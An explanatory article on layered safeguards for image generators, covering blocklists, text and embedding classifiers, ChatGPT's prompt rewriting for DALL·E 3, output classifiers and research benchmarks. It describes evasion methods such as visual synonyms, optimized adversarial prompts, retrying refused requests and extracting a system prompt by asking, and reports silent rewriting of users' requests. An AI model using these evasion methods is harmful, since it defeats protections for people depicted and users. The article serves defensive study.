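# Prompt rewriting and output classifiers as layered safeguards for image generation

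## The parts of a guarded image generator

A text-to-image system produces a new picture from a written description. OpenAI's DALL·E, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Google's Gemini image models are among the best known. Companies that sell access to these systems forbid some kinds of pictures, such as graphic gore or sexual images of real people, and enforce these rules mostly with software placed around the image model. An *input filter* checks the request before the model generates an image. In *prompt rewriting*, which OpenAI and Microsoft call prompt transformation, a language model replaces the request with its own text. An *output classifier* examines the finished picture and can withhold it.

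DALL·E 3, released in October 2023, is the best documented case. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists the company's safeguards and gives test results for several of them. OpenAI has since retired the model, but its newer systems still check requests before generation and the resulting images afterward.

### From words to a picture

The *prompt* is the text a user types. Neural networks work on numbers, so software splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. "Veterinarian" may be one token or three, depending on the vocabulary. A neural network called the *text encoder* then turns the tokens into an *embedding*, which consists of lists of numbers that represent what the prompt describes. Training tends to give texts with related meanings similar embeddings, so the embedding of "a vet with a dog"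 should be closer to that of "an animal doctor" than to that of "a suspension bridge".

The image model receives the prompt only as an embedding. VentureBeat called DALL·E 3 a classic diffusion transformer, a model that learned to reconstruct images by removing noise. During training, the developers add random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to predict that noise with the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps, using the embedding at every step to move towards a picture that fits the prompt.

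A random number generator produces the starting noise from a number called the *seed*. The same prompt, seed, model and settings produce the same picture, or very nearly. A new seed changes the noise and therefore the picture, giving a different vet, animal and room.

Because of this randomness, the same prompt can yield a harmless picture nine times and a prohibited one the tenth, and checking only the prompt cannot predict which will appear. An early version of OpenAI's DALL·E 3, for example, occasionally produced suggestive images from innocent prompts, including one that described a person enjoying a picnic in a park.

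### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Many of the checks in a guarded generator are *classifiers*, models that sort items into categories, here "allowed" and "prohibited". A classifier's raw output is a *score*, usually between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a *threshold*, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. Google's lesson *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter. An email that scores 0.75 has an estimated 75% likelihood of being spam, but the threshold determines whether it goes to the spam folder. An image classifier's scores need not be accurate probabilities, as long as prohibited pictures mostly score higher than harmless ones.

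Every decision then has one of four outcomes. A *true positive* is a prohibited picture that the system blocks, and a *false positive* is a harmless picture that it blocks by mistake. A *false negative*, or miss, is a prohibited picture that gets through. A *true negative* is a harmless picture that reaches the user as it should. Two rates follow from these counts:

- miss rate = misses ÷ all prohibited pictures (one minus the true positive rate)
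- false positive rate = false positives ÷ all harmless pictures

Suppose that a service generates 1,020 pictures, of which 20 break its rules, and that its operator tries two thresholds.

| Threshold | Prohibited pictures blocked | Miss rate | Harmless pictures blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 of 20 | 25% | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 18 of 20 | 10% | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |

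Lowering the threshold blocks three more prohibited pictures, but also forty more harmless ones. At 0.5, the system blocks 68 pictures, and 50 of them, almost three in four, are harmless. When harmless requests far outnumber prohibited ones, even a 5% false positive rate means that most people whose requests are refused have done nothing wrong. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the operator needs a better classifier.

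### A veterinarian passes through DALL·E 3

The earliest safeguard in DALL·E 3 was filtered training data. OpenAI removed the most explicit material (graphic sexual and violent images, and some hate symbols) because a model that has seen few pictures of a certain kind usually draws that kind badly.

OpenAI had done much the same for DALL·E 2. For each category, it wrote a specification, collected a few hundred positive and negative examples, and enlarged the set by active learning, which selects the most useful images for people to label next. It then ran the resulting classifier over the whole dataset with a conservative threshold. The Decoder reported that the filtering removed about 5% of the data, including many harmless images. OpenAI accepted the loss because it is much easier to add data later than to remove something a model has already learned.

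The data filters biased the model against generating women, because women appeared disproportionately often in the sexual imagery that the filters caught. To try to correct this in DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. Data filtering was still not enough by itself, because the early version of DALL·E 3 could produce nudity and sexual content.

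Suppose a user types "A portrait of a veterinarian" into ChatGPT in October 2023. OpenAI used this prompt in the system card to illustrate rewriting. The prompt's path through the other layers is reconstructed from the card's list of safeguards. OpenAI does not state that the safeguards ran in the order listed, and some may have run at the same time.

1. ChatGPT, then built on the language model GPT-4, reads the request. It can decline to write an image prompt on a sensitive topic, but an animal doctor is not one, so it carries on.
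2. A prompt classifier, such as OpenAI's Moderation API (a service that scores text for prohibited content), examines the messages between the user and ChatGPT. A violation would end in a refusal. This request should score close to zero.
3. A *blocklist*, a list of words or names whose presence causes a refusal, finds no match.
4. ChatGPT rewrites the request. The user has left open who the veterinarian is, what they look like and where they are, and ChatGPT fills in such details. Adding specifics that the user left open is *grounding*, and the text that results is the *revised prompt*.
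5. DALL·E 3 receives the revised prompt and generates a picture from fresh noise.
6. Output classifiers score the picture. Nothing crosses a threshold, and the user sees a veterinarian.

In OpenAI's illustration, ChatGPT expanded a user's five-word prompt into several different, more detailed scene descriptions, and the image model worked from these rather than the user's original words. OpenAI does not say whether the blocklists were applied to the user's prompt, the revised prompt or both, which matters when rewriting adds or removes a sensitive term.

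### Where a prohibited request could stop

Several of these parts could block a request for a picture of a real politician or athlete. ChatGPT could refuse it, a blocklist could match the name, or an output classifier built to detect public figures could withhold the finished picture. With rewriting, the user still receives a picture, though not quite the one requested. In one of OpenAI's examples, rewriting changed a prompt for LeBron James as a jockey into a prompt for "a professional basketball player" as a jockey.

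OpenAI measured where such requests ended up. It took 500 prompts from its trial with early users, chosen because they were likely to produce public figures, and ran them through the launch version of the system:

| Outcome | Share of the 500 prompts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image-generation component refused | 29.0% |
| Picture without a public figure | 36.5% (the remainder) |
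| Picture of a public figure | about 0.7% |

The second row may cover more than one safeguard, since OpenAI gives the output classifier only as an example of what blocked requests at that stage. The figures also don't separate pictures that rewriting made harmless from those that would have contained no public figure anyway. OpenAI chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble, so the refusal rates are a poor guide to how often the system would have refused an ordinary user.

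When an output classifier, the last check, flagged a picture as sexually suggestive, the system could resubmit the prompt to DALL·E 3 with a special marker. The marker switched on a version of the noise-removal process that steered the picture away from what the classifier scored as suggestive. A user with an innocent prompt could then receive a milder picture instead of a refusal.

Providers use several checks because each one works from different evidence. An input filter can stop a request before the provider uses computing time to generate a picture, but it examines only the text. It can miss a *visual synonym*, a harmless word for something that looks like prohibited content, such as "red liquid" for blood. OpenAI cited visual synonyms as a weakness of input classifiers and a reason for having several layers.

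Rewriting also has gaps. The early model sometimes drew public figures from prompts that no longer named them, as OpenAI's basketball example shows. A blocklist can't catch these prompts because they contain no name to match, so only the image is left to check. But DALL·E 3's classifier for suggestive images used only the image, not the conversation that led to it, and image classifiers also make mistakes.

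OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how much a second check added in tests with prompts designed to provoke violations. An automated grader judged 685 of the resulting images to be prohibited. The image check caught 598 of them, and the prompt check caught 60 of the remaining 87, leaving 27. OpenAI measured only the benefit in these tests, but each added check also brings its own false positives. Two checks that each block 1% of harmless requests can together block up to 2%.

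### From DALL·E 2 to the current systems

OpenAI introduced the first DALL·E in January 2021 and DALL·E 2 a year later. It presented the removal of explicit images from DALL·E 2's training data as a way to limit violent, hateful and adult pictures. The public first gained access through a beta in mid-2022, according to ITdaily's *OpenAI retires AI image model DALL-E*.

When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August of that year, it instead published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could run it at home and delete the safety check that came with the code. Filters on a company's servers don't affect these copies. Only safeguards inside the model remain, and users can weaken even those by training the model further.

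DALL·E 3 followed in October 2023, with ChatGPT between the user and the image model. In March 2025, OpenAI changed that arrangement by introducing *native image generation*, in which GPT-4o, the multimodal model that holds the conversation, also makes the pictures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator as embedded deep in the model's architecture. The new system could also transform a user's own images. Google had released a similar function for Gemini shortly before. The Decoder noted that OpenAI loosened its content rules at the same time, with chief executive Sam Altman promising room for potentially offensive content "within reason".

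Developers got access to gpt-image-1 in April 2025 and gpt-image-1.5 that December, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. OpenAI published its system card for Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026. Images 2.5 came out on 8 September and Images 2.6 on 4 November, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*.

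OpenAI has removed DALL·E 3 from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page now lists the removal among past deprecations. According to the page, the company notified developers on 14 November 2025 and set the removal of both DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 for 12 May 2026. Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* reported that a separate DALL-E tool inside ChatGPT was due to close on 30 August 2026. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI was directing developers to the two versions of its 2.6 model, Sunburst and Flare, and had scheduled GPT-Image-2 to shut down on 10 February 2027.

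The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how OpenAI again starts by filtering the training data. Language models then compare each request with the content policy before it reaches the image generator. After that, a "safety reasoning model", a multimodal model trained to reason about the user's intent and the policy, checks all input text and images and the finished picture. The checks on uploaded images are new since the 2023 list, added because users can now ask for changes to a photograph of a real person.

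The 2.5 card does not mention blocklists or prompt rewriting among the layers, though OpenAI may still use both. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, which reasons before generating an image, to turn adversarial requests into safe ones, much as DALL·E 3's rewriting step did.

Images 2.6 can also make animated GIFs, which are harder to check than still images. Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the movement or the order of the frames can violate the rules even when each frame is harmless. OpenAI added restrictions for GIFs, some stricter than its rules for still images, but acknowledged that such violations remain difficult to detect.

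## Screening the request before an image is made

Input filters come in four main kinds. Blocklists match the request against forbidden words, and trained text classifiers give it a score. Embedding filters compare the prompt's embedding with those of prohibited concepts. A language model can also refuse to pass the request on. All four work before an image exists, which limits their accuracy.

### Forecasting a picture from its prompt

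A provider's rules mostly concern pictures, so an input filter's verdict amounts to a forecast, which can be wrong in both directions.

To label the training images for DALL·E 3's classifier for suggestive images, OpenAI first ran users' prompts through a text moderation API and gave each image the label of its prompt. Some labels were wrong because prompts that the API flagged as unsafe could still produce safe images. These errors made the classifier worse, so OpenAI corrected the labels with a tool that scored the images themselves.

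A harmless prompt can also produce an unsafe picture, as the picnic in the park did. OpenAI saw this most clearly in pictures of women. *ART* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) automatically tests image models for such failures, to protect users whose prompts are harmless.

How often a risky prompt produces a risky picture depends heavily on the image model. In *InGuard* (2026), researchers at Alibaba generated a picture from each of their test prompts with five openly available models, and a vision-language model labelled the results. Prompts for pornographic pictures produced one 76.9% of the time on HunyuanImage-2.1 but 30.5% on FLUX.2-klein. At most 3.2% of the pictures from any group of harmless prompts were labelled risky.

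A filter that blocked all the pornographic prompts would have judged the requests correctly, but on FLUX.2-klein, more than two-thirds of the images it prevented would have been acceptable. Whether those refusals count as false positives depends on whether the provider prohibits requesting pornographic images or only generating them.

Researchers face the same choice when they label test prompts. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) labels prompts by their output, generating two pictures per prompt and counting the prompt as successful if either is risky. Under that rule, a prompt with a 30% chance of producing a prohibited picture each time would count as successful 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²). The filter tests below instead label each prompt by what it asks for.

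### Blocklists

Checking the typed text against a blocklist takes almost no computation and returns either a match or no match. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) timed DALL·E 2's responses to 25 words and names that it always rejected, alternating between the normal spelling of each and an altered one. DALL·E 2 rejected the normal spellings within 0.25 seconds. It also rejected the altered spellings, but always later and after less regular delays, so the researchers inferred that a blocklist stood in front of a slower filter.

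Blocklists match exact words, so they are weak against rewording. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Latent Guard* using CoPro, a test set for which a language model wrote unsafe prompts around 723 harmful concepts and a safe counterpart to each prompt. A blocklist of those concepts classified 80.5% of the prompts correctly when the unsafe ones contained the listed words, but only 54.9% when synonyms replaced those words. Letting every prompt through would have scored 50%, because half of them were safe.

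On a second group of concepts, the list's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 48.2%. Because the set was evenly divided between safe and unsafe prompts, a result below 50% means that the list blocked more safe prompts than unsafe ones. The list searched for strings of letters, which can also appear inside unrelated words.

Blocklists remain in use because they are easy to change. An operator can add a newly elected president's name the same day, whereas a classifier may need new training data. OpenAI added more public figures' names to its blocklist after early users of DALL·E 3 received pictures of such figures.

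### Text classifiers

A text classifier also takes the request as text but returns one or more scores. The version of OpenAI's Moderation API that Villa and colleagues used gave eleven scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. It flagged a text when a score reached a threshold, which OpenAI had not specified. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can respond to phrasings that nobody put on a list.

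Screening time depends on the size of the model. According to *InGuard*, services that must answer in real time tend to use compact language models, whose small capacity limits their accuracy. A larger model can be more accurate but costs more to run.

In *GuardT2I*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested commercial classifiers on six collections of evasive prompts, some written by people and some generated by programs. For each collection, they set each filter's threshold to catch 95% of the evasive prompts, then counted the harmless prompts it blocked. Their own filter, GuardT2I, works differently and is included here for comparison.

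| Filter | Lowest false positive rate | Highest | Average of six collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.7% | 59.1% | 27.6% |
| AWS Comprehend | 5.0% | 95.6% | 49.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 1.1% | 98.3% | 62.7% |
| GuardT2I | 0.4% | 41.7% | 19.3% |

A 95% detection rate is a demanding target, and a provider could accept less. Still, the results within each row vary widely. All three commercial services did worst on I2P, a collection of about 4,700 human-written prompts that avoid explicit words. OpenAI's classifier would have had to block 59% of harmless prompts to catch 95% of these, but under 1% to catch the same share of the machine-made prompts in Ring-A-Bell.

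*AEIOU* (2024) offers a reason why a filter's detection rate can vary widely between test sets. Some evasion methods search for other wordings, while others adjust a prompt until the text encoder gives it nearly the same embedding as an explicit one. A filter that resists one method won't necessarily resist another, so a detection rate is hard to interpret unless the test set is named.

### The dispute over the Moderation API

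Villa and colleagues tried to find out whether the Moderation API, which OpenAI's 2023 system card gives as an example of a check on ChatGPT messages, was among the filters around the image models. They sent 3,402 adversarial prompts in 27 languages through DALL·E 3's developer API and classified the same prompts with the Moderation API.

| Moderation API's verdict | DALL·E 3 accepted | DALL·E 3 rejected |
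|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 344 |
| Did not flag | 1,731 | 1,308 |

DALL·E 3 accepted 19 prompts that the Moderation API flagged. It would have rejected them if a flag were enough to block a request, so the researchers concluded that DALL·E 3 did not query the API before rewriting the prompt. They then checked the revised prompts behind the images that DALL·E 3 had delivered. The API flagged 11 of those too, and the researchers concluded that it did not appear to influence rejections at all.

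OpenAI's statement and the first of these findings can both be true. The system card describes conversations in ChatGPT, while the counts come from the developer API, and OpenAI says in the card that the two routes had different safeguards in some cases. Villa and colleagues also found differences when they prompted the language model on each route to output its instructions, although parts of such output can be fabricated. OpenAI could have used the Moderation API to screen chat messages but not requests sent through the developer API. It could also have changed the arrangement after publishing the card in October 2023.

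The counts don't support the claim that the Moderation API had no influence. DALL·E 3 rejected 95% of the flagged prompts but only 43% of the others. Other filters that react to the same obviously harmful wording could explain the gap, as could a moderation classifier with a higher threshold than the public one. The flagged prompts it accepted rule out little besides a filter that blocks every prompt above the public threshold.

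### Comparing embeddings

An embedding filter condenses the text encoder's output for the prompt into one list of numbers, *p*, and does the same for every prohibited concept, *c*. The usual measure of how close two such lists are is their *cosine similarity*:

similarity(*p*, *c*) = (*p* · *c*) ÷ (‖*p*‖ × ‖*c*‖)

The filter computes the numerator, *p* · *c*, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. ‖*p*‖ is the length of *p*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For *p* = (3, 4) and *c* = (4, 3), the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. The similarity has a maximum of 1, when the two lists point in the same direction, and is 0 when they are at right angles. The filter blocks the prompt if its similarity to any prohibited concept exceeds a threshold.

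The plain version of this hardly works, although in principle it should catch synonyms because related meanings have similar embeddings. Liu and colleagues tried it with CLIP, the text encoder in several Stable Diffusion models, and it classified only 62.8% of CoPro's prompts correctly even when the prohibited word was present, and 55.7% with synonyms. The embedding of a whole prompt mixes the offending word with the rest of the sentence, which can outweigh it.

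Latent Guard adds a small trained layer on top of the text encoder. The layer weights each word of the prompt by its relevance to the concept being checked. When it checks "a man gets murdered" against the concept "murder", it should give "murdered" a high weight and "man" a very low one. During training, the layer learns to move this prompt closer to the concept and a safe version, "a man gets kissed", further away.

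The safe twins were essential. When Liu and colleagues left them out, Latent Guard's *AUC* on synonyms dropped from 0.91 to 0.61. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The full version correctly classified 86.8% of CoPro's prompts that used the listed words and 82.8% of those that used synonyms. It took about a millisecond per prompt, because the image generator has to compute the prompt's embedding anyway and the operator can compute the concept embeddings in advance.

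As with a blocklist, the operator can add a concept without retraining, but the filter's accuracy depends on which concepts are listed. On a separate collection called Unsafe Diffusion, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 54.8% when the researchers kept only a tenth of the concepts.

GuardT2I, which Yang and colleagues presented the same year, turns the embedding back into words. The researchers trained a language model on ten million image captions to reconstruct each caption from its embedding. An ordinary prompt comes back almost unchanged, but an evasive prompt, which may look like nonsense to a reader, tends to come back as a plain description of the explicit picture. GuardT2I then checks the reconstruction against a list of 25 words and measures how much it differs from the original prompt. The second check alone had an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.60 for the word list.

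GuardT2I took 0.059 seconds to check a prompt, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 took almost 18 seconds to make an image on the same hardware. The filter can run alongside the image model and stop it if the prompt is flagged, so screening doesn't make the user wait longer.

Yang and colleagues also attacked their own filter, GuardT2I, with prompts that a program had optimized to pass the filter and still make the image model produce explicit pictures. Prompts that passed the filter more easily produced explicit pictures less often. At most 16% of the prompts did both, and doubling the number of optimization steps raised this to 24%. GuardT2I's ordinary failures included letting through a prompt that led to a fake news picture of Donald Trump and wrongly flagging prompts because of rare technical terms.

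### Refusal by a language model

A language model such as ChatGPT receives the request, the earlier conversation and the provider's instructions. It returns either a prompt for the image model or a refusal. Context can improve this decision, since the same request may be innocent in one conversation but not in another.

Language models are also less affected by rewording. In Liu and colleagues' test, a model with seven billion parameters correctly classified 74.7% of prompts containing the listed words and 76.4% of those containing synonyms. It took 0.383 seconds per prompt, several hundred times as long as Latent Guard.

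The extra time matters less where a language model already rewrites every prompt, because a refusal can then come from a step the provider runs anyway. When Villa and colleagues timed ChatGPT with GPT-4o, rewriting almost always took less than 4.8 seconds, and drawing the picture took longer. Most of DALL·E 3's rejections through the developer API arrived within five seconds. The fastest took 1.07 seconds, compared with less than 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2. This delay is consistent with a system that runs its language model before it rejects anything, but a slow early filter would also explain it.

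Screening with a language model also introduces inconsistency. DALL·E 3 sometimes rejected a prompt in one request and accepted it in another. Villa and colleagues attribute this to the randomness in how language models generate text. Users can therefore sometimes get past a refusal by repeating the request. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, five attempts have a 41% chance of at least one success. The same randomness means that some users with harmless requests are refused for no apparent reason.

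Replacing one kind of filter with another also changes which errors occur. Villa and colleagues tested 84 adversarial prompts in less common languages on DALL·E 2, which used a blocklist, and DALL·E 3, which used a language model. The two systems disagreed on 19 prompts. DALL·E 3 rejected 11 that DALL·E 2 accepted, and accepted 8 that DALL·E 2 rejected.

### The 2024 filters on newer tests

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several of these filters in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, using eight collections of prompts for nudity or violence and five image generators. They set each filter's threshold so that it blocked 5% of harmless prompts. A separate test used 1,600 prompts from OVERT, a benchmark of harmless requests that closely resemble prohibited ones. The ranges cover results across the different generators.

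| Filter | Harmful prompts caught, at 5% false positives | Harmless OVERT prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source text classifier | 25% | 38% |
| Latent Guard | 40–43% | 14–16% |
| GuardT2I | 40–42% | 26–33% |
| CSTI (decides during generation) | 92–96% | 5–8% |

On these figures, the 2024 filters miss more than half of what they should catch. The text classifier misses even more, but its score is a poor guide to commercial services because it is a free model from 2022 and had the highest average false positive rate (79%) in Yang and colleagues' test. The OVERT column also needs care, because the researchers first adapted the trainable filters on 200 prompts from the benchmark and left the others as released.

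Two teams reported very different results for GuardT2I on prompts from MMA-Diffusion, a program that optimizes prompts against the text encoder. Yang and colleagues, who developed GuardT2I, reported that it detected 95% of them at a false positive rate of 6.6%, while Li and colleagues found that it detected only 55–62% at a rate of 5%. Different harmless prompts and settings may account for much of the gap. Each team was also introducing its own detector, which had the best average in that team's test, so an independent comparison would be more informative than either result.

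Li and colleagues' own detector, CSTI, runs after the image model has started work, so it is not strictly an input filter. At every step, many diffusion models compute one result with the prompt and one without it, and use the difference to steer the picture towards the prompt. CSTI records this difference inside the network at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, then either stops generation or lets it continue. Stopping there saves 61–72% of the generation time. The detection rate ranged from 78% on MMA-Diffusion's prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 to 100% on several other prompt collections.

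Using only step 5, very early in image generation, the detector caught 88% of the nudity prompts and 85% of the violent ones at the same false positive rate. This supports the view that text filters fail partly because they lack information about the picture. However, the operator needs access to the image model's internals and has to train a separate detector for every generator and every kind of harm.

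Before generation, Alibaba's InGuard classifies each prompt as unsafe, risky or benign. Its classifier works on the embeddings from the generator's own text encoder, so it needs no second language model. InGuard refuses unsafe prompts, leaves benign ones unchanged, and alters the embeddings of risky ones to try to produce a milder image. *InGuard* reports a safety rate of 97.9–98.8% across five image models, but that figure reflects the combined effect of prompt screening, altered embeddings and a further check during generation.

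## How a language model rewrites the prompt

An input filter normally either allows a request or blocks it. With rewriting, the user can instead receive a picture of something close to the request. In DALL·E 3, rewriting was also meant to make the pictures better. ChatGPT revised prompts for both safety and image quality in one pass, so a single revised prompt might add a sunset and remove a politician's name.

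### Adding what the user left out

A short prompt leaves much of the picture unspecified. If a prompt asks only for a cat, the image model still has to draw a particular cat in a particular place, and it tends to produce whatever its training data made most likely. OpenAI reports that DALL·E 3 followed instructions more closely when the prompt was more detailed. For example, "an orange cat dancing to calypso music" specifies more of the picture than "a cat dancing to music". OpenAI therefore tuned ChatGPT to expand vague requests into detailed ones.

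In the trial with early users, the people DALL·E 3 drew by default were mostly white, young and female, and its scenes tended to take a Western point of view. Repeating a vague prompt could produce very similar people each time. OpenAI responded by tuning ChatGPT to describe people more diversely when it rewrote prompts. If a user asked only for a veterinarian, ChatGPT would choose the veterinarian's gender and ethnic background, and it could choose differently for the next picture.

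Describing one person in a scene can also change how the model draws another. OpenAI tried two versions of a prompt for a small concert with a woman on violin and a man on guitar. Both versions gave only the guitarist's ethnicity. When the prompt described him as Asian, the model tended to draw the violinist as Asian too, but describing him as African had no such effect on her. A rewriter therefore has to describe both musicians to control how both look.

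OpenAI meant ChatGPT to make these additions only where the prompt lacked them. Early versions added too much and sometimes put people in scenes that didn't need them, which is a failure to follow the user's intent rather than a safety failure.

### Taking out names

The other job was to bring the prompt into line with OpenAI's rules. ChatGPT was supposed to remove public figures' names and describe branded objects generically. OpenAI also counted the grounding of people as part of this job, so adding detail was partly a matter of policy as well. The system card shows three prompts before and after rewriting:

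| Person and scene in the original prompt | Wording in the revised prompt |
|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii, playing the ukulele | "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii" |
| LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby | "A professional basketball player as a jockey" |
| Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit | "a well-respected elderly black politician in a Black Panther suit" |

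In each case, ChatGPT kept the scene and replaced the person with a description. The description of Kim gives only his occupation, while Mandela's also gives his age, race and reputation.

OpenAI printed these pairs because the early model sometimes drew the famous person anyway. Even a prompt as vague as "a famous pop-star" could produce a picture of a real one. If a few very famous people dominate the training pictures for some description, removing the name may not prevent a likeness. A vaguer description would be safer, but it would take the picture further from what the user requested.

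OpenAI treated artists' names similarly. The card compares pictures from a prompt for "a Picasso-inspired cat with abstract features and bright, bold colors" with pictures from the same prompt without the painter's name. The second prompt still describes some visible features of his style. For living artists, OpenAI had the system refuse the request.

### The instructions ChatGPT reportedly followed

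A provider steers a chatbot mainly through a *system prompt*, text that the model receives before the user's first message. Shortly after OpenAI published the system card, The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* printed what appears to be the system prompt for DALL·E 3. Users had obtained it by asking ChatGPT for it. ChatGPT gave the same text on different accounts, which suggests that it didn't make the text up, but OpenAI had not confirmed that the text was real.

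Many of the reported rules are about quality. ChatGPT had to translate every request into English and begin each revised prompt with the type of image, such as a photo or an oil painting. The rest of the prompt had to be a paragraph of more than three sentences that described every part of the picture in concrete terms. Unless the user specified a number, ChatGPT wrote four prompts, as different from one another as possible. The Decoder pointed out that the translation could introduce errors. Translating also meant that any filter placed after the rewriting step would receive English text, whatever language the user had typed.

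Under the rules, ChatGPT had to state each person's descent and gender "using direct terms". It was to vary these realistically, so that not everyone in a given occupation had the same gender or race. It was not to change the number of people or alter memes or the origins of fictional characters. The last exception may be why the superhero's name stayed in the Mandela prompt even though OpenAI wanted branded objects described generically.

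The rules for public figures were stricter. ChatGPT had to replace any reference to a specific person with a generic description that revealed nothing beyond gender and physique. Three details show how OpenAI, if the text is genuine, tried to close gaps:

- The rule applied even if ChatGPT did not recognise the name or the user had misspelled it.
- Revealing titles had to go as well, so that a president became a "politician" and a pope a "religious figure".
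- ChatGPT had to make the change even when the user asked it to leave the prompt alone.

A name could stay if it would appear only as written text in the picture. By these standards, the revised Mandela prompt in the system card included too much identifying detail. The prompt may date from an earlier version of the instructions, or ChatGPT may have followed them loosely.

ChatGPT could name an artist in the rewritten prompt only if the artist's last work was more than 100 years old, as with Van Gogh. For later artists, such as Picasso or Frida Kahlo, it had to replace the name with three adjectives describing the style, a movement or era, and the artist's main medium. This rule covers many more artists than the refusal described in OpenAI's system card, which is for living artists.

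Some of the rules conflicted. One required ChatGPT to refuse to create images of public figures and suggest other ideas, while another required it to replace the name and continue. The hundred-year rule allowed Van Gogh, but a later rule required ChatGPT to replace the name of any creative professional. A language model has to resolve such conflicts again in each conversation, which may be one reason ChatGPT refused some requests and produced altered pictures for similar ones.

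The reported text also instructed ChatGPT to make the substitutions for public figures "silently". The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called the arrangement a "stealth moderation system". Users who get a refusal at least know they have run into a rule, but someone who asked for LeBron James and received a picture of a stranger could not tell whether ChatGPT had removed the name or the image model was bad at likenesses.

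### The revised prompt as developers saw it

Developers who bought access to DALL·E 3 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service could read the rewritten prompt in each response's `revised_prompt` field. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* gives the example "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline". The rewriting model expanded these 6 words to 86, adding a setting sun, the Space Needle, parks, the waters of Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. These details don't make the picture safer. Because the model's output varies, the same request could return a different scene the next time.

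Microsoft's default instructions for the rewriting model included safety guidance meant to reduce requests for public figures, copyrighted characters, and sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content. Developers could not change these instructions or turn rewriting off. Turning it off would have removed both the extra detail and the safety guidance.

An older version of Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?* puts content filtering after rewriting and before image generation. On Azure, the rewriting model could apparently remove an offending phrase before the filter ran, letting through an altered version of a request that the filter would have blocked. The filter could also catch a sensitive term that the rewriting model had introduced.

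Azure retired DALL·E 3 on 4 March 2026, about two months before OpenAI removed the model from its own API. Existing Azure deployments also stopped working.

### OpenAI's test of rewriting set-ups

OpenAI tried six set-ups for rewriting prompts. ChatGPT used either its original instructions or instructions that OpenAI had tuned. In four of the set-ups, a second language model then rewrote ChatGPT's text. This model was either GPT-4 or a version of the older, cheaper GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained further (*fine-tuned*) for the task.

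| Second rewriting model | Score with the original instructions | Score with the tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (the version OpenAI deployed) |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

Tuning the instructions alone raised the score by 3.2 points. Having a second model rewrite the prompt again raised it by 10.3 to 13.1 points, so most of the improvement came from the second rewrite. The choice of second model made little difference. GPT-4 scored half a point higher than the other model with untuned instructions and 1.8 points lower with tuned ones. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the test set, so gaps this small may be due to chance.

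OpenAI nevertheless launched DALL·E 3 with the 64.0 version, citing latency, performance and user experience. A second language model would have made every user wait longer for every picture, including the many whose prompts were fine after the first pass. Providers face this trade-off with any extra layer, but they rarely publish how much measured quality they gave up for speed.

The scores in the table measure how well the rewriting matched the behaviour OpenAI wanted when a prompt didn't describe the people in it. OpenAI's demographic tests checked whether ChatGPT added gender and race to the prompts that needed them, and how varied its choices were. The scores don't measure safety, because a rewriter could get perfect results on these tests and still pass on every request for gore.

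OpenAI describes the scores as aggregate accuracy over several sub-tasks and warns that they are only meaningful relative to one another. A score of 64.0 therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT handled 64% of ordinary users' prompts correctly.

### Does rewriting make a harmful prompt milder?

Villa and colleagues suspected that the language model in front of DALL·E 3 toned down harsh prompts even when it didn't refuse them, which they called *softening*. To test this, they ran each prompt and its revised version through OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores text on 11 categories of harm. Each text therefore has a list of 11 scores, *O* for the original prompt and *R* for the revised one.

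They compared the lists in two ways. The first, theme similarity, is the cosine similarity of *O* and *R*, calculated as in an embedding filter. It shows whether the two texts are harmful in the same way. The second compares the lengths of the lists to find out how much the total harm score changed:

absolute change = (‖*R*‖ − ‖*O*‖) ÷ ‖*O*‖ × 100%

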